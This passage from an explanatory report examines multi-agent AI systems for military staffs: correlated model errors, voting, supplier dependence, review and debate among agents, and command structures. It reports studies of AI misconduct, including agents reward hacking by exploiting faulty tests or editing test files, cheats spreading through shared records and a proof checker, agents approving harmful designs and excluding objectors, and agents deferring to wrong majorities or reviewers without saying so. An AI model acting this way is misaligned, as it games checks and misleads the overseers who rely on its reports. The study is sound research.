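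Critics blamed the students' methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. They also reported that many programs had failed on the same input through faults that looked unrelated, because the failures were connected by the calculation that input required. If a photograph is hard to interpret, two agents could likewise both misread it, each for a different reason.

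Voting reduced failures from about 700 cases per million for the average program to about 40 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the vote would have failed on only about 1.5 cases per million.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the same specification, 200 entry tests and million cases. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

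Agents from different companies failed in the same ways. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, and for some triangles the two differ. The researchers found 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases. Some other failures came from an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification, which every agent had received. A military staff's agents might likewise all receive the same prompt.

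A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that gain came from outvoting the occasional very bad program. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst trio on 419. At the 95th percentile, however, the vote made almost no difference, with single programs failing on 429 cases and trios on 419. When two programs in a trio share a fault, they outvote the correct one.

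### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

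Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

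These percentages cannot serve as r in the vote formula because they measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Faulty answer keys may also inflate the percentages. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and this would affect accurate models most.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. They divided this excess by its largest possible value, so a score of zero means the models are no more alike than chance would predict. The score rose with capability across 130 models, each compared with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

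The same researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In the invented staff, a review agent would therefore be more likely to approve a bad target entry if its model tended to make the same mistakes as the target agent's model.

Kohli's experiment is closer to that kind of review. Nine models from seven developers each read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A review agent makes a similar judgement when it decides whether an intelligence report supports a claim. The experiment used 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the majority label as correct.

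The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time. The models never saw one another's answers, so pressure to conform cannot explain their shared errors.

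Part of the correlation may arise because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, and changing the prompt made little difference. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

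Nobody has published such a correlation for drone photographs or intercepted radio traffic. If Kohli's figure applied to them, the three agents that examined the drilling trucks would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

### Does mixing models help?

Using different models somewhat reduces shared mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, then took majority votes among groups of three or five programs. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24–27% for programs from a single model. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference, so three copies of one model with differently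 worded instructions are a poor substitute for three different models.

However, groups of five from one model solved 94% of the problems, compared with 91% for mixed groups. Strong models passed the initial screening more often, so they probably supplied more of the same-model groups. A headquarters that adds a weak model for variety could lose more accuracy than it gains.

The choice of models also affects how similar the failures are. On an index where zero means independent failure, the least similar pair of models scored 0.80 and the most similar scored 2.40. Unusual inputs made failures more alike, raising the average from 2.04 to 3.39. This is a bad sign for military use, because a second opinion is most valuable in unfamiliar situations.

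Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict both studies from 2025, but the tasks and measures were different. The 2025 studies looked at whether models chose the same wrong answer, whereas two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. It is unclear whether better models will make mixing models more or less useful, so a headquarters would have to measure how correlated their errors are on its own tasks.

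Relying on copies of one model carries another risk in war. An enemy with access to the same commercial model could test decoys against it before using them, and a decoy that fools one copy would probably fool the rest. Against a mixed set of models, the enemy would have to find a decoy that works on all of them.

Using different models does not correct an error in the data feed they share. If software crops the drilling company's sign out of the picture, every model receives an image of trucks without a sign. Similarly, in experiments by Yu and colleagues, an error in the material that all agents shared did far more damage than an error at one agent. A second kind of evidence, such as a report from someone who has seen the yard, would help more here than a fourth model.

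### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for consensus voting. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system breaks a job into small steps, and five agents running on several different models attempt each step. Software groups answers with the same meaning and chooses the largest group. If the vote is too close, the system adds agents, up to 13.

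Patel and colleagues report that when agents are each wrong 5% of the time, a vote among five lowers the error rate to 0.11%, and expanding the vote to 13 lowers it to 3.4 per million. They describe this as an evaluation on invoices, customer support and contracts, but they give no number of trials, and their appendix derives the figures from the binomial formula, which holds only if the agents err independently. For 13 agents, the formula actually gives about 1 error per million, while 3.4 is the standard they set out to meet.

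Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. They put the correlation at 0.08 for models from different families, far below Kohli's 0.391. Their own bound for correlated errors is:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) · (independent error rate) + ρ · p

Here ρ is the correlation and p is the error rate of one agent. Like the three-checker example, the bound treats correlation as a common cause that makes all the agents fail at once. With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than a thousand times the headline figure of 3.4 per million, and adding agents does not reduce it. The bound guarantees the headline figure only if the correlation is below 0.0001.

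Expanding the vote doesn't solve this, because the vote expands only when agents disagree. If three agents all mistake drilling trucks for launchers, their vote is unanimous and the system accepts it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that consensus cannot correct a bias all the agents share. Their method suits random errors, such as a misread invoice total, so it might well help a supply agent that adds up fuel stocks.

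Proving such a low error rate by experiment would also be hard. Even with no failures, a tester would need nearly 900,000 independent trials to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3.4 per million. Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

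### Dependence on one supplier

Agents from a single supplier can all become unavailable on the same day, however accurate they are. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, then Maven's only supplier of language models, exposed Maven to this risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and barred military contractors from unrelated business with it.

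Courts have since ruled both for and against the designation. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled against it, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Popular AI notes that the ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a partisan law blog, identifies that court as the D.C. Circuit. Appeals from California go to a different court, so the September decision was apparently made in a separate case and did not overturn the August ruling.

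The speed of the change matters more to a commander than the legal outcome. A dispute between a company and a government department can remove the model behind every agent on a staff, even if neither side has found a technical fault. The Pentagon's promise never again to depend on a single model addresses that risk but gives limited protection against shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

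Two suppliers may also depend on the same servers. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If half of each supplier's outages come from a cloud service they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time.

The staff will have written its prompts and checks to suit the old model, and a replacement will make some different mistakes. In the invented staff, a switch during an operation would change all six agents at once, when the commander had the least time to learn where the new model goes wrong. A second supplier is therefore most useful if the staff has already run its own tasks on that supplier's model and compared the errors.

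## Do agents check one another's work?

Agents in a team often leave errors unchecked, even when one of them is assigned to review the work. An agent with a narrow task may never look at the whole product, or may notice a problem and leave it to another agent. Agents also give up correct answers when the others disagree, and copy shortcuts that the system has accepted. Discussion corrects some mistakes but can also remove the disagreement that would have alerted a human to a problem.

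### A date that nobody checked

In the case of the misdated photograph, no agent on the invented staff, not even the review agent, was assigned to check when the drone took the picture, yet the commander received a page marked as reviewed.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar lapses in teams that wrote software or business proposals. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work. In one run, an agent designed a news recommender that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the request without mentioning the conflict. In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical objections by email. The other agents ignored the objections and dropped the objectors from later emails.

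These lapses varied by model. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 produced clearly less ethical work than a single agent running the same model. The difference nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 on two kinds of task, but not on the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general difference between teams and single agents for two GPT models, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings.

### Nine agents and a sepsis program

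Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between missing sepsis cases and overspending.

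One study compared programs written by a single agent with programs written by a team, in which a manager agent split the job among eight coding agents that shared a workspace but could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

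A second task, a recommender that traded page views against misinformation, reversed the order. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12–17 points. On ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, and most other models had smaller ones. A headquarters therefore could not predict how a team would behave from tests of the model alone or from the team's results on a different task.

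Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem because someone else could act. Psychologists know it from studies of bystanders in emergencies. To measure it in agents, Srinivasan's team had a language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, saw that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it.

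Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and repair, the gap fell to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of the original gap. On the news recommender task, they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

Even the 84% does not prove causation, because the researchers randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams but did not assign how much testing they did. The single agent also had the full task description, while each coding agent worked from the manager's handoff. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that comparisons between agent designs often fail to separate the effects of better coordination from those of better information.

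### Why a safety lead helped

The researchers then changed the teams to see what would close the gap. The table shows how many points each change added to the basic team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Change to the team | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
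| One agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The effect of group chat varied widely around the average. On the sepsis task, group chat added 54 points for Mythos Preview and nothing for Opus 4.6. Mutual review did not reliably help either, whether the reviewer was a partner, a peer or the manager, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety also failed, perhaps because each could still leave the work to the other seven.

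The safety lead was a single coding agent responsible for making the finished program meet the safety goal. This gave it a reason to run the complete program, and it could change any file to repair the problems it found. On the sepsis task, about three-quarters of the safety lead's benefit was associated with more testing and with finding and repairing more problems.

The safety document listed the requirements for the whole system. The manager wrote it before dividing the job, and every coding agent received it. Teams with the document did not test more or find more problems. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it worked differently from the lead, by making each agent more cautious in its own part of the job, which would explain why the two worked best together.

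On the news recommender, the lead alone added almost nothing, but the combination closed about two-thirds of the gap. On the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, adding only an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation was enough to beat the single agent. All the agents ran on Claude models, and the researchers could score every finished program against known answers, which a military staff cannot do with a strike plan before carrying it out.

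### How an accepted cheat spreads

Bad behavior can spread through a team of agents even when the team's instructions forbid it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

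Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code around the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it passed the faulty test by naming specific test inputs, by adjusting a value, against the rules, to fit the test, or by altering the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest.

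Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Planting one accepted cheat in the record had a similar effect, raising the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. This suggests that the gap did not arise only because some problems tempted more agents than others.

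Cheating could also start without an example, as Luna's 44% shows. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a single added sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had caught them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could still see a way to pass. Of the 172 agents that read it, 59 went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed. In that case, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82% when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

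Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings.

The habit did not always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

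Most of these results come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The task also made cheating unusually attractive, since honest work could never pass.

In a Google DeepMind case study, 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. The news site tbreak reports that one agent found a hole in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, messaged their peers and filed complaints, but according to Vaid, they had no tools to stop the spread.

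### When debate helps and when it hides a mistake

Designers often try to catch errors through debate, in which agents answer separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that a form of debate beat a majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions. The debates started from deliberately varied answers, and the agents stated how confident they were.

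Ordinary debate also does some good. In tests of 23 openly available models, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that answers changed for the better in 7.6% of cases and for the worse in 4.0%. But a vote among independent answers did at least as well for the same amount of computing. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), which tested one small model on four sets of questions, agents in a wrong minority adopted the correct majority answer 65–79% of the time, but agents in a correct minority also gave in to a wrong majority 23–51% of the time. Training agents to choose whose answers to consult cut the rate of giving in to a wrong majority to 18% or less.

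An agent that gives in to its peers may still carry traces of its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked small models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" while three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer. Agents gave in on 8% to 90% of questions, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the internal activity of agents that had given in still indicated the right country. Hiding an agent's earlier answer raised one model's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%, so a visible record of first answers may help agents keep their original answers.

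Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a correct minority can win. When nearly every agent is wrong, each round multiplies the share holding the right answer by about:

1 − c · a + (1 − c) · γ

The correct minority grows if *c* is below γ / (γ + *a*). Here *c* is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* is the probability that it then adopts that answer as its own. Gamma (γ) measures how much more often agents that see dissent move towards the right answer than away from it.

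With a at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The correct share grows by 16% a round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% a round if they hide it 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on tasks in which each agent held different clues, much as specialists on a staff do, and only the combined clues gave the answer. Discussion became more useful when agents were told to answer honestly and less useful when they were told to value cohesion. Models that reason at length before answering adopted the majority's answer too readily, which kept them above the threshold under every instruction.

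Debate can also do harm without lowering accuracy. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy rose by less than one point. Before the debate, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong verdicts were split votes, which could have prompted a closer look. After three rounds, all 22 wrong verdicts were unanimous.

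Peer pressure explains only part of the rise in unanimity. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other answers, unanimity rose about 80% as much as when they saw other answers. The main comparison covers only 291 of 600 programs, because unreadable responses removed many of the disputed ones. Shu recommends running any outside check before the agents reconsider or see one another's answers.

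### Giving a reviewer the power to refuse

A reviewer can be ignored if it has no authority, but one with too much can replace right decisions with wrong ones. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tried giving reviewers an explicit list of permitted actions. This stopped the harmful reversals in only one of two models, and that model also began to decline useful corrections. Shu cites a similar result from *Minority Sentinel* (2026), in which a language model read whole debates and could overturn the majority. Only 43% of its reversals were correct, compared with 81% of those made by a more cautious trained system.

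Letting a checking agent reject work may be safer than letting it substitute another answer, since rejected work is sent back. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial data-analysis system whose critic agents can reject work that fails criteria set in advance. The paper reports that the system caught more than 90% of errors before users saw them, at an overhead of 38.6%. Both figures come from the company that built the system, and the 90% figure can't include errors that nobody noticed.

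Deference can also be hard to see afterwards. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) studied financial audits in which agents received a reviewer's unsupported opinion. Agents that changed their figure to match the reviewer's usually worked out the new figure from the case and did not cite the reviewer, so anyone reading the record would see two calculations that agreed.

### What this suggests for the review agent

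The experiments used civilian tasks, so applying their results to the invented staff is an inference. The review agent would probably catch more errors if it were responsible for the soundness of the whole target entry, including the age of the evidence. It would need to see the photograph and be able to stop the page. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that asking all six agents to watch for old evidence would be a weaker safeguard.

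The review agent should also record its judgement before it reads the coordinator's summary, and the commander's page should carry any objection in the review agent's own words. Otherwise the coordinator might fold the objection into a compromise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that even teams that knew which member was the expert did 6–41% worse than they could have, because they blended its view with the others'. Blending also protected them against hostile input, so a staff that always followed its review agent would be more exposed if an enemy deceived that agent.

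Shortcuts could spread through the target forms. For example, the target agent might enter the day the file arrived because the form rejects a blank observation date. Vaid's results suggest that other agents may start doing the same if the software accepts the entry and they can read it. Accepting "unknown" as a date would remove the incentive. Deleting a bad entry from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has only proposed testing this.

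A stronger review agent would still make mistakes. If it wrongly blocked a strike on real launchers, the enemy could keep shelling the road while civilians used it. The staff would need to count wrongful refusals as well as missed errors when deciding how much power to give it.

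## Should agents be directed from the centre or act on the commander's intent?

A designer has to decide how many decisions agents may make for themselves. Under central direction, a coordinator assigns every task and checks every result. Checking stops some errors from spreading, but a mistake by the coordinator can reach every agent. Under mission command, subordinates learn the purpose of an operation and choose their own methods. Armies delegate this way because plans fail and communications are lost, but it relies on qualities that agents only partly have. The experiments support central checking when a job splits into separate parts. They do not test what agents do after losing contact with their commander, which is when delegation matters most.

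### Why armies delegate

The U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine traces mission command to Prussian reformers who rethought command after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, believed that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to name the objective and leave the tactical details to subordinates. The method became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", and entered the German regulations in 1888.

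The American doctrine gives much the same reasons for delegating. The enemy may do something unforeseen, a road may become impassable, or a unit may use up supplies faster than expected. One commander cannot know enough to make every decision, and the officer on the spot often sees more. Communications also fail, and subordinates who cannot reach their commander must depart from orders that no longer fit. If in doubt, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

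American paratroopers acted on their commander's intent in Sicily in July 1943, after high winds scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure.

The doctrine recommends giving subordinates more freedom in some operations than in others. An air assault or a river crossing needs tighter control than a pursuit because many units must synchronize their movements. Commanders also weigh the level of risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, training, trust and shared understanding. They remain responsible for what their subordinates do even when they delegate authority.

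The U.S. Air Force combines both approaches in the formula "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". Aircraft are scarce and can reach any part of a theatre, so one commander sets priorities for all of them. The units that fly the missions work out the details.

### What central coordination does for agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (This is not the Kim group that studied models' shared wrong answers.) They ran 260 combinations of team, task and model, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the systems had the same tools and computing budget. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair, command-line work and crafting objects in the game Minecraft.

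| Arrangement | How the agents work | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Error-amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole job | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents never communicate, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Centralized | A star around a coordinator that checks the results | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | A mesh in which agents debate | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
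| Hybrid | A star with some direct links between specialists | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The paper defines the factors in the last column as the extra computing work that comes from failures of coordination, which the researchers estimated from the text the agents produced. The factors don't count wrong answers, so they don't show that a coordinator cuts errors to about a quarter. For wrong answers, the researchers defined a separate ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones.

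The factor of 17.2 is puzzling even as a measure of work, because independent agents exchanged no messages, so they had no coordination to fail, and they took only 58% more turns than a single agent. The researchers used one value per arrangement for all six kinds of task, so readers cannot tell from it whether research, for example, amplifies errors more than planning does. The factor by itself did not significantly predict success in their statistical model.

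The kind of task mattered far more. On financial analysis, centralized teams solved 63% of the problems, compared with 35% for a single agent. One specialist could read company filings while another read the news and a third studied the effect on operations. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, centralized teams solved 28% and single agents 57%. Coordinators split a three-step job into needless parts, such as having one agent check an inventory that every agent could already see. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, made the same distinction between parallel and sequential work.

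Across all tasks, the average gain from using a team was close to zero. The most robust finding was that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems in a task. Models have improved since, so one good agent may now be enough for many of the tasks where these teams did better.

Larger teams also use more of their budget for coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning in teams of more than three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building applications at about eight, but it measured the text processed per agent, not the quality of the result.

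Military staff work includes both kinds of task. Reading a day's reports from several districts resembles the financial analysis, because agents can divide the reports among themselves. Planning a strike resembles the crafting, because the weapon depends on the target and the route depends on the weapon. A coordinator with several specialists may suit reading reports better than planning strikes. However, none of the six tasks included an enemy trying to mislead the agents.

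### When the coordinator is wrong

Earlier work also favoured a hierarchy. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, each with one faulty agent planted in it. The researchers either rewrote that agent's instructions so that it would make hidden mistakes or altered its messages directly. Across programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains.

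Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top, which could compare several versions of an answer from agents working on the same problem. The invented staff's coordinator receives only one account of the enemy, from one fusion agent, so it would need a second source to notice a discrepancy.

In the two hierarchies, the faulty agent was also always a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic that produced the final result. The experiment therefore shows how well a sound coordinator limits the damage from a faulty specialist, but it did not test a faulty coordinator. In *From Spark to Fire*, the outdated notice spread much further when it started at the centre of a star network than with a worker.

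On the web-research task, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams did better with strong specialists than with a strong coordinator, which suggests that the strongest model should not automatically go to the coordinator. But that result concerns average accuracy, and a headquarters also has to consider the worst case, in which one mistaken coordinator misdirects five sound specialists.

Removing the coordinator would not solve the problem, because in a mesh any agent can spread an error directly to all the others. It may be better to keep the star but let specialists challenge the coordinator. Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance by both telling every agent that it could challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to correct them.

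### The price of another layer

Every layer between the reports and the commander is another chance for something to drop out. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models how many of N separate findings reach the final answer when a staff has k layers:

Y = Cᵏ · μᵏ⁻¹ · N¹⁻ᵟ

C is the chance that a single finding is retained in one summary, and μ (mu) is the chance that an agent follows its brief. Delta (δ) measures how much the share of items an agent keeps falls as it is given more of them.

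If the layers are equally wide, each agent combines N^(1/k) items, and each item survives that summary with probability C · N^(−δ/k). Multiplying these probabilities across k layers gives the formula, Cᵏ · N^(−δ). Splitting the work into smaller batches therefore leaves the crowding loss unchanged, while each added layer brings another factor of C and another brief that an agent could misunderstand.

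He estimates C at 0.571, μ at 0.939 and δ at 0.34. With 100 findings, a single agent would include about 12 in its answer, and a two-layer staff about 6. But the staff's top agent reads 10 summaries instead of 100 findings, so fewer errors can enter the one working memory that lasts for the whole job. With these estimates, two or three layers give the best balance. A single agent's cost also rises faster than the number of findings. Above about 400 findings, two layers include more of them in the answer than one agent does for the same money.

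The exact numbers are doubtful. The value of C comes from research agents running web searches, and a search result counted as kept if the agent's next turn named it. When a search returned a single page, the agent named it 57% of the time. In some of the other cases, the page was probably irrelevant and the agent was right to ignore it. The model also counts all findings alike, even a report of a hospital beside the target. A commander wants a staff to leave out most of what it reads, so which findings are kept matters more than what share.

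### How an order loses its purpose

The same study estimates from 1,012 labelled runs in the MAST collection that about one brief in sixteen is misunderstood and sends an agent off target. If briefs fail independently, at least one would go wrong in about 27% of jobs where a coordinator briefs five specialists. The estimate relies mostly on one framework, and the runs used older models.

An order can also lose its purpose even when every agent follows its brief exactly. The invented staff's commander wants the road kept safe from artillery until the civilians have left. The coordinator turns this into a brief for the force agent: "Propose aircraft to destroy the launchers in the yard by 18:00." The brief includes a target, a method and a deadline, but omits the reason for the strike and the condition that would make it unnecessary. If the civilians leave at 17:00, the force agent will still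 propose aircraft, and an agent that follows instructions more closely would be more likely to make this mistake.

To prevent this, Army doctrine calls for commanders to write the intent themselves, in a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. It also recommends delivering the intent face to face, so that subordinates can ask questions at once. In 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up an opposing Confederate army, left the method to him and asked to see his plan. Sherman's reply showed Grant that he had understood.

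A staff of agents could adopt both habits. Software can easily send the commander's exact words to every agent, and each agent can reply with its plan and the conditions under which it would stop. The reply would be weaker evidence of understanding than Sherman's letter, because a language model can restate an order fluently and still act on a different reading of it.

The commander's own words may be ambiguous too. The civilians might leave the road but stay in the houses beside it, and "artillery" might or might not include mortars. In an Australian Army research paper, *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone (2026) argues that ordinary language is a poor way to command machines. It evolved among both allies and rivals, so it leaves room for ambiguity and deception, whereas engineers designed programming languages to instruct computers. Armies limit misunderstandings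 with standard phrases and training. Freestone thinks these methods would make agents safer, but not safe enough for work that involves high trust or autonomous decisions. The paper recommends limiting language models to low-stakes tasks such as summarizing, querying and translating.

However, a formal language can only cover situations its designers foresaw, and commanders state their intent in ordinary language because they expect surprises. Fixed fields can also lose meaning, as when the target agent's form had no place for "probably". An order to an agent should probably use fixed fields for places, times and permissions, and include the commander's sentence unchanged. If the two conflict, the agent should stop and ask.

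### Do agents meet the conditions for mission command?

The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Intent, orders and decisions about how much risk to accept come mainly from the commander, while the other four principles depend heavily on subordinates.

Agents are competent at many tasks, but unevenly. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites results from METR, which measures how long a task models can complete. In 2023 models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert four minutes, and by August 2026 they had the same chance on tasks that take more than 16 hours. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six and twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older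 had solved. A captain who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a map, but a commander cannot assume that an agent that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at an easier one, so each task needs its own test.

Trust is harder to transfer from soldiers to agents. Soldiers earn it through shared experience and character, and they answer for what they do. An agent cannot be held to account, as Nichols acknowledges, so the commander has to take responsibility for every risk. The commander can base trust only on a record of how often the agent has been right on similar work, and a change of model can make that record worthless.

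Agents have some advantages in shared understanding, because they can all receive the same doctrine, map and orders, and none of them will skip the annexes. But in a star network, each specialist knows only what the coordinator passes on. Under the doctrine, subordinates are also expected to contradict their superiors frankly, but in the debate experiments agents with the right answer often gave in to a wrong majority.

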